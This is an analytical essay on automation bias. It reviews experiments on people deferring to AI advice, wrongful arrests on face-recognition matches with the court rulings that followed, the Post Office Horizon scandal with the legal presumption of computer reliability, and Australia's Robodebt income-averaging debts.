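The clearest evidence in the other direction comes from a trivia tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and played 24 matches alongside AI teammates. For each bonus question, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers with their confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The tournament's 16 AI systems ranged in accuracy from 30% to 80%.

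The teams' accuracy rose from 43% before they saw the AIs' answers to 82% afterwards. They abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in only 1.7% of the 666 cases where they had started right. They made the opposite error, failing to adopt an AI's right answer when their own was wrong, in 3.9% of cases.

The 1.7% is less reassuring than it looks, because the teams rarely faced real opposition. In 604 of the 666 cases, at least one of the AIs backed the team's right answer. In the 62 cases where neither did, teams gave up their answer 12.9% of the time. These percentages work out to 11 abandoned answers in the whole tournament, 8 of them in those 62 cases. A rate based on 8 answers is very uncertain, though it is still far below the losses in the film experiments. (The counts also need some caution, since the cases for the two types of error add up to 1,664 and the paper reports 1,440 decisions.)

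Gor and colleagues write that over-reliance rose above 10% when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, but their table does not support this. Teams abandoned no answers in the 421 cases where the AIs agreed, and all 11 abandoned answers came when the two AIs disagreed. The 12.9% refers to cases where neither AI agreed with the team, but two AIs can both contradict a team while giving different answers. The 421 cases may include some where the AIs shared a wrong answer, in which case the teams resisted every time. If they include only shared right answers, the tournament provides no evidence about the danger of machines that agree on an error.

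Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, in each of which participants followed an algorithm no more than a human expert. Participants decided which teacher's contract a school should not renew, given a prediction about the teachers' performance from either the algorithm or the expert. The experiments had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and the last group were all civil servants.

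In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction when it concerned a teacher from an ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype selective adherence. They did not find it among the civil servants, who took part soon after a scandal over the Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits. They suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to such bias, which is plausible but untested.

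The decisions were hypothetical, and participants gave no answer of their own before seeing the prediction. The comparison with a human expert also doesn't show whether people relied too much on both the machine and the expert. The Greek teachers did something similar with grades. In both cases, what the advice was and the fact that someone had already given an answer seem to have mattered at least as much as whether the source was a machine.

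### Confidence and difficulty

The participants knew the film questions were hard. Without AI, those who were not playing for money rated their confidence at 30 out of 100. The quiz teams gave up right answers more often when they were unsure of them. They were confident in 632 of the 666 right answers they started with and gave up 1.3% of those, compared with 8.8% of the 34 they were unsure about. When neither AI agreed with them, they gave up about 5 of 56 confident answers and 3 of 6 unsure ones. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, saw the same tendency in conversations with a language model, where students gave way more often the less sure they had been.

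Giving way when unsure is often correct, and confident people also hold on to wrong answers. When the quiz teams had a wrong answer and an AI offered the right one, confident teams failed to take it 16.9% of the time and unsure teams 1.1%. So making people more confident would lead them to keep some wrong answers as well as some right ones. It would help only where people tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

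Difficulty can't explain the Greek teachers' behavior, because they could get the fair grade by counting the correct answers on a list. They may still have been unsure of that grade. Grading usually involves discretion, so a teacher who sees that four out of five answers are correct can still wonder whether a colleague or a system had some reason for giving 5.

### What expertise protects against

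Experience helped Dratsch's radiologists, but even the most experienced were right on fewer than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The quiz players were also experts, in a game that rewards players for judging accurately what they know. Gor and colleagues also found that some strong teams ignored right answers from the AIs, while some weak teams accepted wrong ones.

The doctors in both experiments averaged more than ten years of practice and did no better than the internet users tested earlier. But their medical knowledge did not apply to an invented disease. They needed to compare recovery rates across four groups of patients in their heads, a statistical skill that general practice may not teach. Expertise seems to protect people when it gives them their own way to check the output. A professional title does not help with a case outside that expertise, so an agency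 that relies on "expert review" should ask which part of the output the expert can check.

The Greek data are weak evidence that more qualified people defer more. The AI label increased the error on harsh grades by 0.44 points among teachers with a master's degree or doctorate, and by about 0.49 among those who rated themselves highly on technology. The effects were close to zero for teachers without those degrees and for those who rated themselves lower. Monash Business School presents the more qualified teachers as the most likely to defer. The paper makes a more cautious claim because the ranges of uncertainty for some of the groups overlap. Finding a significant effect in one group but not in another does not establish that the groups differ.

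### What payment changes

Paying for accuracy helped in the film experiments, but it raised the rate of declining by a few points at most when AI was available. The researchers had predicted that payment would make people without AI decline more often and that AI would weaken this effect, but there was no sign that AI weakened it.

Putting money at stake did make people use the advice less. In Study 2, participants with access to the model asked for its answer on an average of 4.93 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.44 when it was not. In Study 4, everyone saw the advice, and payment still doubled the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%. Some people therefore knew enough to reject the model's answer but did so only when money was at stake. Even so, in both studies, paid participants with AI got about half as many answers right as paid participants without it.

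Payment did not restore "I don't know" responses, because the participants thought they were right. With equal gains and losses of 10 cents, answering pays whenever the chance of being correct is above 50%. In Study 2, paid participants with access to AI put their confidence at 73.5 out of 100. At that level of accuracy, they would have earned nearly 5 cents per question by answering every one. In fact, 17% of their answers were correct and about 81% were wrong, so they lost more than 6 cents per question, while those without AI lost a little over 1 cent. Multiplying both the reward and the penalty by 100 might make people check the answer more carefully, but the threshold would still be 50%, so the higher stakes alone would not give anyone who trusts the answer a reason to decline.

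Shaw and Nave also tried incentives and time pressure, and neither eliminated the harm done by wrong answers. None of these experiments can show what happens when a mistake puts someone in jail or a reviewer loses their job. In an office, the reviewer may be penalized for rejecting an output but not for accepting a wrong one, so higher stakes for the reviewer do not necessarily encourage accuracy.

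### When machines agree with each other

The quiz teams treated agreement between the two AIs as a sign of reliability. When both gave the same right answer, teams that could switch to it did so 82% of the time. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one AI was right. This caution helped teams keep right answers, but it also kept them from correcting wrong ones. In 31 cases, one AI supported a team's wrong answer while the other gave the right one, and teams kept their wrong answer in 64.5% of these cases. A machine can therefore do damage by stopping people from correcting a wrong answer, as well as by leading them to abandon a right one.

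A second opinion seems to have much the same effect whoever gives it. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) showed participants a second opinion alongside an AI's advice, and its effect did not differ significantly whether they were told it came from a peer or from another AI.

Agreement between two AI systems is weaker evidence, however, if both are built on the same language model, because they may share its errors. The tournament's 16 systems drew on a handful of models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and often combined several. The players knew their AI teammates only by nicknames such as "Magicarp", so they could not tell whether two matching answers came from systems that shared a model.

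## Arrests made on a face match despite evidence against it

In Reno, Officer Richard Jager arrested Jason Killinger, a truck driver, for trespassing after face-recognition software at the Peppermill casino matched Killinger to another man. The casino had barred that man, called M.E. in court papers, six months earlier for sleeping on the premises. Jager's body camera recorded him talking through the evidence against the match for about 80 minutes as he made the arrest. Experiments usually record what people decide, but not how they reason about such evidence.

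The complaint that Keyser-Cooper filed for Killinger transcribes much of the recording. The transcription has errors (one timestamp reads 5:54:69), but Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* gives one of Jager's longer remarks in nearly the same words. Keyser-Cooper's claims about what happened before Jager arrived and what he was thinking are allegations.

### From a fake licence to a contact at the licensing office

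Killinger was leaving the casino after three in the morning when, Keyser-Cooper alleges, a guard greeted him as "Mike" and asked for identification. He showed a Nevada Real ID licence, which the state issues only to people who bring documents such as a passport or birth certificate to a licensing office. The guard apologized and backed off, but moments later other guards surrounded and handcuffed Killinger. The greeting suggests that the first guard had already taken him for M.E. If so, the licence alone changed that guard's mind. Keyser-Cooper does not explain why the other guards then detained him.

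When Jager arrived, the guards told him about the licence and the match, which they described as 100 percent. He compared Killinger's licence with the casino's copy of M.E.'s and called the conflict "super weird". He reasoned that, because the software had found a match, Killinger had either "presented a fake identification the first time" or was presenting one now. In both cases Killinger would be M.E., and Jager left out the possibility that they were two men, each with a genuine licence.

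He then asked the Reno police to check both licences. Both were valid, and neither man had ever been arrested. A records check is a good way to find a forgery, and this one had found none, but Jager still trusted the match. "I have a feeling these are both the same guy," he said, and he supposed that Killinger was somehow making false identification.

Jager next phoned his supervisor, told him about the 100% match and the two names, and said that the photographs looked like the same man. The supervisor answered that "we're going to have to arrest this guy" and check his fingerprints. Jager set out the alternatives only after that. Either Killinger was who he said he was, which Jager doubted because "their software is pretty cool" and because Killinger was acting suspiciously, or he had "a hookup with the DMV", Nevada's licensing office, which had registered him under two names and two dates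 of birth. According to Keyser-Cooper, the supervisor never asked whether Killinger had any other identification. The supervisor was the only person in a position to review Jager's reasoning, and he had heard the case from Jager, who already accepted the match.

Killinger asked Jager to compare the endorsements on the two licences, which allowed Killinger, but not M.E., to drive tankers and double trailers. Keyser-Cooper says that Jager confirmed the difference but did not change his decision. The difference fit his theory, because anyone who obtains a second identity will have a second licence with different details on it. The theory could explain any document Killinger might produce. When Killinger offered a pay stub, Jager replied that "the only way is going to get the fingerprints done".

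Skitka's simulator experiment left open whether people who defer to a machine have looked at the evidence against it. In this one case, the recording shows that Jager had. He held the licence, had it checked and discussed it with several people. At each step he used the match to decide what the licence meant.

### What the theory had to assume

If Killinger was M.E., then a man the casino had thrown out for sleeping had also persuaded someone at a state office to issue him a second genuine licence. The match was therefore no more likely to be correct than it was that he had obtained such a licence. The other explanation was that the software had confused two men who looked alike, which is how face recognition usually goes wrong.

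In later testimony, the Peppermill's security director put the false positive rate of the casino's facial recognition system at around 10%, while a former guard put it closer to 50%, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. Neither figure comes from a published count. The guard meant the share of alerts that were wrong, and the director's figure makes sense only if he did too. "False positive rate" can also mean the share of innocent visitors flagged, but a system that flagged a tenth of them would be useless.

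On the director's figure, the odds that an alert was right were 9 to 1 before anyone looked at a licence. Suppose again that 95% of innocent visitors would show a valid licence in a name other than the barred person's. Killinger's licence should then have made him more likely innocent than not, unless more than about one in ten barred visitors could produce a second genuine licence. On the guard's figure, it should have done so unless nearly all barred visitors could produce one.

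Jager didn't know either figure. He told Killinger that "usually those systems are pretty good" and that the police had used them to catch homicide suspects. He also took the score of 100 percent at face value, although a similarity score is not the probability that a match is correct. The former guard says he received up to a dozen false alerts a day with scores of 100 percent, sometimes for people who looked nothing alike.

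The fingerprint check that Jager treated as decisive was also a poor test of his theory that Killinger and M.E. were one man with two names. Keyser-Cooper says the prints identified him as Killinger while he was still in jail. But M.E. had never been arrested, so the database may have held no prints under that name. A match to Killinger's prints could then confirm his name without showing that he had never used M.E.'s.

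The case continued despite the fingerprint evidence. The city charged Killinger with trespassing under his own name, though the casino had never barred anyone by that name. At the trial in November 2023, according to Keyser-Cooper, a prosecutor would not agree to a permanent dismissal because the police fraud unit was still investigating. The judge dismissed the charge but gave the city a year to refile it.

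A city attorney could not confirm that Killinger was the man in the casino's records and referred the case to Detective Monique Sheahan. She watched police footage of M.E. receiving his trespass notice and saw that he was not Killinger. She also found no evidence of a conspiracy at the licensing office.

### What favoured the officer

Keyser-Cooper concedes that the two men's faces strongly resemble each other, and Jager called their licence photographs "strikingly similar". Jager had been called to a casino before dawn, people sometimes carry false papers, and his supervisor told him to make the arrest. He also acknowledged that he might be wrong. He decided against a second charge "just in case he is the name he presented", and he told the jail staff that he "kinda" believed Killinger.

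But the resemblance added little to the match, because Jager and the software were judging the same face. When he told Killinger that the computer "makes the same determinations that my feeble human brain does", he was counting one piece of evidence twice.

The other details on the two licences were evidence against the match. Jager's arrest report called the personal details fairly similar and eye colour the only major difference. Keyser-Cooper says that Killinger was four inches taller and 50 pounds heavier. She gives the age gap as five years in one place and seven in another. Weight changes and people misjudge eye colour, but a four-inch difference in height between two adults is hard to explain if both licences are accurate.

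### How doubt led to jail

Police normally issue a citation, a written notice to appear in court, for a trespass like this one. Jager told Killinger that he couldn't have one: "I can't identify you and unfortunately that means they can't cite you." Keyser-Cooper concludes that if Killinger had falsely admitted to being M.E., he would have received a citation and gone home. That is her reading of Jager's remarks, but it follows from the rule he explained, since an admission would have settled the question of identity.

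Killinger's licence should have counted as evidence that the police had the wrong man, but Jager took it as evidence that Killinger's identity was uncertain. Under the department's rules, that was a reason to jail him, so the licence made his position worse. He spent about eleven hours in custody, according to his lawyer.

Jager then repeated the theory in his report, for readers who had not been there. He wrote that Killinger had presented "conflicting identification". Killinger had shown one licence, and the conflicting one came from the casino's file on M.E. The phrase is accurate only if both licences belonged to the same person, which was the point in dispute. A prosecutor reading it would have no reason to suspect that one of the licences was somebody else's. Keyser-Cooper calls the phrase a deliberate fabrication. The recording is also consistent with a milder view, because Jager had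 told his supervisor and a colleague much the same thing and seems to have half believed it. But she also says that he left out of the report the other documents Killinger had in his pocket and his car, which is harder to explain as a sincere mistake.

### The lawsuit in Reno

The casino has settled with Killinger, and the case against the police continues. Jager gave sworn pretrial testimony in January 2026. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that he said he had responded to matches in the same way up to hundreds of times. Judge Miranda Du has since allowed Killinger to add the city as a defendant. Killinger's lawyers now allege that Reno officers have made thousands of unlawful arrests on face matches because the department never trained them in what a match means. If Jager's estimate is right, his handling of Killinger was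 fairly routine for him, but the estimate does not show how many of the other people he dealt with were innocent.

In the latest step Biometric Update reports, Killinger's lawyers asked Du to rule without a jury trial that the city is liable. They filed evidence that superiors ordered Sheahan not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful. If that is true, the department found its own error and kept it out of files that might have warned other officers. Their policing expert also argues that the arrest would have broken Nevada law even if Killinger had been the barred man. If the court accepted that argument, it could decide for Killinger without saying much about face recognition.

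### Four other arrests

Robert Dillon's case is the closest to Killinger's, because an investigator already had evidence against the match. In November 2023, a man reportedly tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. According to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), an officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a screen, and a search using those grainy pictures returned Dillon as a 93% match. Dillon lived about 300 miles away, but the restaurant's manager had recognized the suspect as a regular customer. The investigator had also searched the licence-plate readers and found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the area within 48 hours of the incident.

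The empty plate search proves little, because a guilty man could have come in someone else's car. It is much harder to see how a man could be a regular at a restaurant five hours from his home. Dillon also told an officer by phone that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose (WUWF, *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest*, 2026). The photographs may have been too poor to show a scar, but witnesses who had seen the suspect could have said whether he had one.

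The police obtained a warrant anyway, using the match and a restaurant employee's choice of Dillon from a photo lineup. Dillon was in the lineup because the software had found him similar to the suspect, so the employee's choice was weak confirmation for the same reason as Jager's impression of Killinger's face. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the warrant application left out the plate search, the distance, Dillon's denial and his distinctive features. If that is true, the judge who signed the warrant had no chance to weigh the contrary evidence. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charge more than two months later, after his lawyer showed that he had been at work on the day of the alleged crime.

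Police apparently never asked for the bank records of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, which were the best evidence against the face match that led to her arrest. *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing*, a contributor's post by Wendela, mostly follows Lipps's own lawsuit, so the details here are allegations. An investigator in West Fargo, North Dakota, searched with a photograph from a fake ID that a bank thief had used, and the software returned Lipps's picture from social media. A Fargo detective then requested a warrant, although no witness from the banks had identified her and, Lipps says, she did not look like the woman in the surveillance footage. Marshals arrested her in July 2025. She spent nearly six months in jail before her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. By then she had lost her home and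 her car.

Also, the photograph on a fake ID may not show the person who carries it, so even a perfect match with Lipps would have shown only whose picture was on the card.

Alain Vizcay Osorio's case began in August 2024, when a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The fullest account is *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, published by the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a clear image of the man's face through a face-recognition system, which returned a police photograph of Osorio and a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer concluded that the profile was also Osorio's, for reasons that are not on record. Osorio says he and the suspect had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair, and that their head shape, haircut, features and skin tone all differed.

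The evidence against this match was in the two pictures Kilmer says he compared. In his sworn statement, he wrote that he had found Osorio's photograph using "investigative tools" and that the two men matched, but he did not mention face recognition. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, and he got out on bail after about two weeks. (ID Tech, a trade news site, puts the arrest in 2024.) Prosecutors dropped the case in May after Osorio showed that he had been working in Nebraska on the day in question.

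Police in Phoenix also decided that two names belonged to one man. According to ABC15's *ABOUT FACE*, witnesses to a 1998 murder identified a man called Gilbert Sanchez Rosado, who fled. In 2024, investigators searched databases with his old licence photograph, received about 250 possible matches and settled on Javier Lorenzano-Nunez. The police and prosecutors say that the two names are aliases of one person. Defence lawyers say that DNA, fingerprints and handwriting all excluded Lorenzano-Nunez, and that nothing tied him to Arizona. The court dismissed the charge in August 2025, but the case remains open and the police, who stand by it, may yet prove right. Still, nearly all of the 250 candidates must have been wrong, so the alias theory needs strong evidence besides the face match.

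### When a match is grounds for an arrest

In the United States, police need probable cause to arrest someone. Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest (2026)* (2026) describes this as a fair probability that the person committed the offence, based on the facts police know. This standard is much lower than proof, so an arrest can be lawful even if the person is innocent.

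Some police rules already treat a face match as an investigative lead that does not establish probable cause. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet does so, and the Florence police had a similar rule when Kilmer sought his warrant. The model policy does allow officers to use face recognition on someone under arrest who appears to be carrying false identification. Applying that exception to Killinger would be circular, because the match was the main reason to think his identification was false.

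Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith let the suit proceed, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime (quoted in ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

The warrant was Kilmer's best defence, because a warrant that looks valid normally defeats a claim of false arrest. It does not if the officer knowingly or recklessly made false or misleading statements to obtain it, and there would have been no probable cause without them. Meredith found that Osorio's allegations met this test. Apart from the "investigative tools" and the claimed match, Kilmer's statement only described the crime and did not connect Osorio to it. Kilmer had notice from the police department's own rule that a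 match was not enough, and he had not told the court that he was relying on one.

Kilmer cited *Snyder v. United States*, in which a court held that failing to verify information did not make an arrest unlawful. Meredith answered that nobody in *Snyder* had accused the officer of misleading a judge, and that the information came from an FBI file. In his view, failing to check the FBI's work is materially different from doing nothing to corroborate an AI's output.

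Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. He argued that no earlier case had held that relying on face recognition alone was unconstitutional. Meredith replied that earlier rulings against using unreliable evidence and against misleading a judge were enough, and that the violation would have been obvious even without them. He imagined a detective walking down a street after a bank robbery and consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, about each passer-by. When the answer is finally yes, the detective requests a warrant and credits his "investigative tools". Any reasonable officer would know that this was not enough, and Meredith thought that unquestioning trust in face recognition was not very different in principle.

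The comparison understates the value of a face match, which does make it more likely that someone is the suspect, whereas the toy's answer is no evidence at all. Meredith acknowledged that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy. His argument works better as a point about the detective, who did nothing that would have exposed a wrong answer from either.

Kilmer had asked for judgment before either side gathered evidence, so Meredith had to take Osorio's allegations as true. The ruling therefore does not establish that Kilmer broke the law. Meredith added that Kilmer could still receive immunity if evidence later showed there was more to the story.

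The ruling also does not decide Killinger's case. A federal trial judge in Kentucky cannot bind one in Nevada, and on the facts Osorio alleges, the two men plainly looked different. Reno's lawyers can answer that Jager compared the faces himself and saw a real resemblance. A court would then have to decide whether an officer corroborates a match by agreeing with it. If that counts as corroboration, the requirement will do little to protect innocent people who resemble the suspect.

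Porcha Woodruff lost a similar suit in 2025. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking, partly because of a face match, and held her for ten hours when she was eight months pregnant. The ACLU (2024) argued in a supporting brief that when a witness identifies someone solely because of a face search, the identification is inherently suggestive. That argument would have helped Dillon too. Judge Judith Levy called Woodruff's arrest "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed the suit, finding that her lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause and that the officer was not immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled her out as an accomplice (Insurance Journal, 2025).

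The two rulings are compatible, since Osorio alleges that Kilmer knew his evidence was inadequate and hid this, while Levy saw no such knowledge in Woodruff's case. But together they give officers mixed incentives. If liability depends on the contrary evidence an officer knew about, an officer who never asks for an alibi is safer than one who asks and then explains it away. Under Levy's reasoning, Jager, who checked the licences and arrested Killinger anyway, would be more exposed to liability than an officer who had never looked at them. Meredith's ruling gives officers a reason to check, because it treats the absence of any checking as part of the wrong.

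### Why the known cases give no error rate

Recording Law reports that, by the ACLU's count, Dillon was at least the fifteenth person in the United States known to have been wrongly arrested after a false face match. We can't calculate a rate of wrongful arrests from this, because nobody knows how many arrests police have made on face matches in total. The count is also incomplete. Someone who pleads guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail, or who can't find a lawyer, may never appear in it.

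The known cases are also unrepresentative. People who can prove that a match was wrong tend to have unusually good evidence, such as proof that they were at work in another state. People with only a denial are less likely to clear their names, so their cases stay hidden. And when an officer believes a person's licence and lets them go, there is no arrest to sue over. A Peppermill guard allegedly apologized to Killinger, and if his colleagues had done the same, there would be no court record of the incident. To find out how often contrary evidence fails, a police force would have to log every match its officers receive, what evidence they had against it, and what they did next.

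## How the accused person comes to carry the burden of proof

Dillon, Lipps and Osorio each cleared themselves after a false face match by proving they had been somewhere else, though the law did not require them to. The burden of proof is the duty to prove one's claim, and the side that has it loses if nobody can prove anything. In a criminal trial the prosecution has the burden, and in a dispute over a debt it normally falls on whoever says the money is owed.

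An institution can shift the burden of proof without changing the law. It treats a machine's output as fact, tells the person what they have done or what they owe, and leaves them to disprove it. If they can't, the output stands, however weak the evidence for it was. The result depends largely on which records the person can get, and the institution often controls those records.

### Horizon and the missing money

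In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. The sub-postmasters who ran many of these branches entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. If a branch held less, the Post Office could demand the difference and prosecute the sub-postmaster for theft or fraud. It brought these prosecutions itself, so the organization that claimed to have lost the money also investigated the loss and decided what evidence to hand over.

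Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports around 1,000, probably because it includes cases that other bodies prosecuted.

An innocent sub-postmaster could offer a count of the till, the branch's paperwork and a denial. These helped little, because a thief's till would also be short and a thief would also deny stealing. The evidence that could distinguish a software fault from theft was in the transaction logs and the record of errors that engineers had already found, which Fujitsu and the Post Office held. According to Solicitors Journal, evidence to the public inquiry showed that the Post Office knew of bugs that a sub-postmaster could not have noticed and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted.

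Post Office helpline staff also told many callers that nobody else was having the trouble they described. A single unexplained shortfall is easy to blame on a careless or dishonest branch, but similar complaints from dozens of unconnected branches are much harder to explain unless their shared software is at fault. This was the best argument available to sub-postmasters, who had no access to the system, and those who thought they were alone could not make it.

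### The presumption that the computer was working

English law made their position worse. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept a computer-generated statement out of evidence unless the party using it showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the result. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. Since repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that the presumption is rebuttable. If a defendant can show that the software may not have been working, the party relying on it must prove that it was.

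The prosecution has to rule out a software fault only after the accused finds signs that the software "may" have failed. In Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, a member of the House of Lords points out that the necessary evidence is unlikely to be available without access to the system.

In an argument summarized by Solicitors Journal, the barrister Paul Marshall blames the Law Commission's mistaken beliefs that most computer errors are apparent to the operator and that most result from what the operator typed in. Horizon's bugs were not apparent to sub-postmasters, but if the first belief were true, a sub-postmaster who could not point to an error would probably not have had one.

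The presumption that a computer is reliable also cannot establish how often a shortfall means theft, which a court needs to know. Horizon could work properly in nearly every branch and still cause many of the shortfalls if few sub-postmasters were stealing, just as the casino camera rarely flagged an innocent visitor but was still wrong in most of its alerts.

Sources disagree about how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal?* says the presumption was central to the trial of Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster, and that the challenge of rebutting it is usually insurmountable. Nick Wallis, a journalist who has followed the scandal for years, writes in Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* that, to his knowledge, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a sub-postmaster's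 case. Both may be right, because a prosecutor who doesn't have to prove that the software worked has no reason to mention the presumption. But if Wallis is right, the withheld error records probably did more damage than the presumption, since a defendant who had them could have used them to rebut it.

The sub-postmasters got those records into court by suing together. In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office*, Mr Justice Fraser concluded that software errors in Horizon could have caused apparent shortfalls. Courts overturned dozens of convictions in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the rest with a single Act. By 30 September 2026, redress schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The department also promises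 an independent review for postmasters who were told they had too little evidence for a fixed-sum offer, so some still lack records years after the court found against Horizon.

### Where reform stands

The Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti tried twice in 2026 to remove the presumption, and failed both times. In February she proposed bringing back section 69, arguing that the presumption in effect reverses the criminal burden of proof in some cases (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). But section 69 dates from 1984, and the UK Government warns that if Parliament reinstated it today, it could cover text messages, emails and social media posts, so prosecutors might have to show that every phone was working properly.

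Her second amendment, in March, was narrower. A court could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Prosecutors would not have had to prove reliability when it was obvious. The amendment would have helped someone in a sub-postmaster's position only if they could learn enough about the software to challenge it, so it would have required the courts' rule-makers to provide a reasonable opportunity to do so.

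Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, said in the March debate (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026) that he had the impression the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. He said she had also told him that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to pass formal tests before courts rely on their output. He observed that criminal justice in those countries had continued to function.

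In June 2026, while discussing expert witnesses, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because the common law governs that. If the same limit applies to computer evidence, new rules could make a prosecutor hand over error logs but could not abolish the presumption. Another minister, Lord Stockwood, had said in February that work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. The government's call for evidence on the subject closed in April 2025 and still listed no outcome in September 2026.

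In a press release about the call for evidence, the UK Government blamed the Post Office cases on "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence" and said that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. That is true, and a witness who sincerely believed in Horizon could have vouched for it under section 69 too. But section 69 required someone to claim that the computer was working, which a defence lawyer could then question, whereas under the presumption the prosecution need not make that claim. The government acknowledged in the same press release that a change could put more onus on the party supplying the evidence.

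### A year's income spread evenly

Horizon's false shortfalls came from faulty software. Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, did its arithmetic correctly but produced false debts because it relied on an assumption that was often untrue.

The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. According to LSJ, an Australian law journal, it spread a person's annual income figure from the tax office evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had told the welfare department. But the law based each fortnight's payment on what the person actually earned in that fortnight, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

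An invented example shows how an honest person ends up in debt. A benefit pays $500 a fortnight. Recipients can earn $100 a fortnight without losing anything, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. A casual fruit packer earns $1,300 in each of 10 fortnights of the year and claims no benefit for them. In the other 16 she has no work, correctly reports no earnings, and receives the full $500. Her employer keeps her on its books all year, so the tax record shows $13,000 earned over 26 fortnights, an average of $500.

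| For each of the 16 fortnights on benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $300 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $500 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $200 |

Over 16 fortnights the apparent debt is $3,200, or $3,520 with a 10% penalty. Every figure the packer reported was true, and so was the tax office's total. But the total is no evidence that she lied, because it would be $13,000 whether she earned the money when she said she did or a little every fortnight (a likelihood ratio of 1 in Bayes' rule).

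Income averaging works for somebody who earns the same wage all year. *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the Royal Commission (the public inquiry into robodebt), says averaging is unlikely to be accurate for many people who don't work standard full-time hours. It is particularly inaccurate for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

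A gap between tax records and reported income can still be a good reason to ask questions. The department's compliance officers used to contact the recipient, examine the file and get information from employers under their legal powers before deciding whether a debt existed. Under Robodebt, according to a Royal Commission passage reprinted by Self-Employed Australia, recipients were given an income figure and a period, which might not match the period they had worked. They then had to supply details to contradict this information or face a debt and possibly a 10% penalty.

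The fruit packer would need payslips or bank statements, perhaps several years old, showing when she earned the money. Her employer and her bank might have them, and the department, unlike her, had the power to demand them. The department already had her fortnightly reports, but it gave them little weight because they were what it was questioning.

Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The average was a little over A$4,000 each, which is a lot of money for someone on benefits but too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Someone who owed nothing could reasonably decide that paying was cheaper than proving it.

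*Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, says that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government kept it going until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income. That month it also conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against one recipient, Deanna Amato, was unlawful. Her case challenged the averaging method itself, whereas a recipient who found the right payslips only got their own debt cancelled, and the department could go on averaging everyone else's income.

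### Fraud findings that nobody answered

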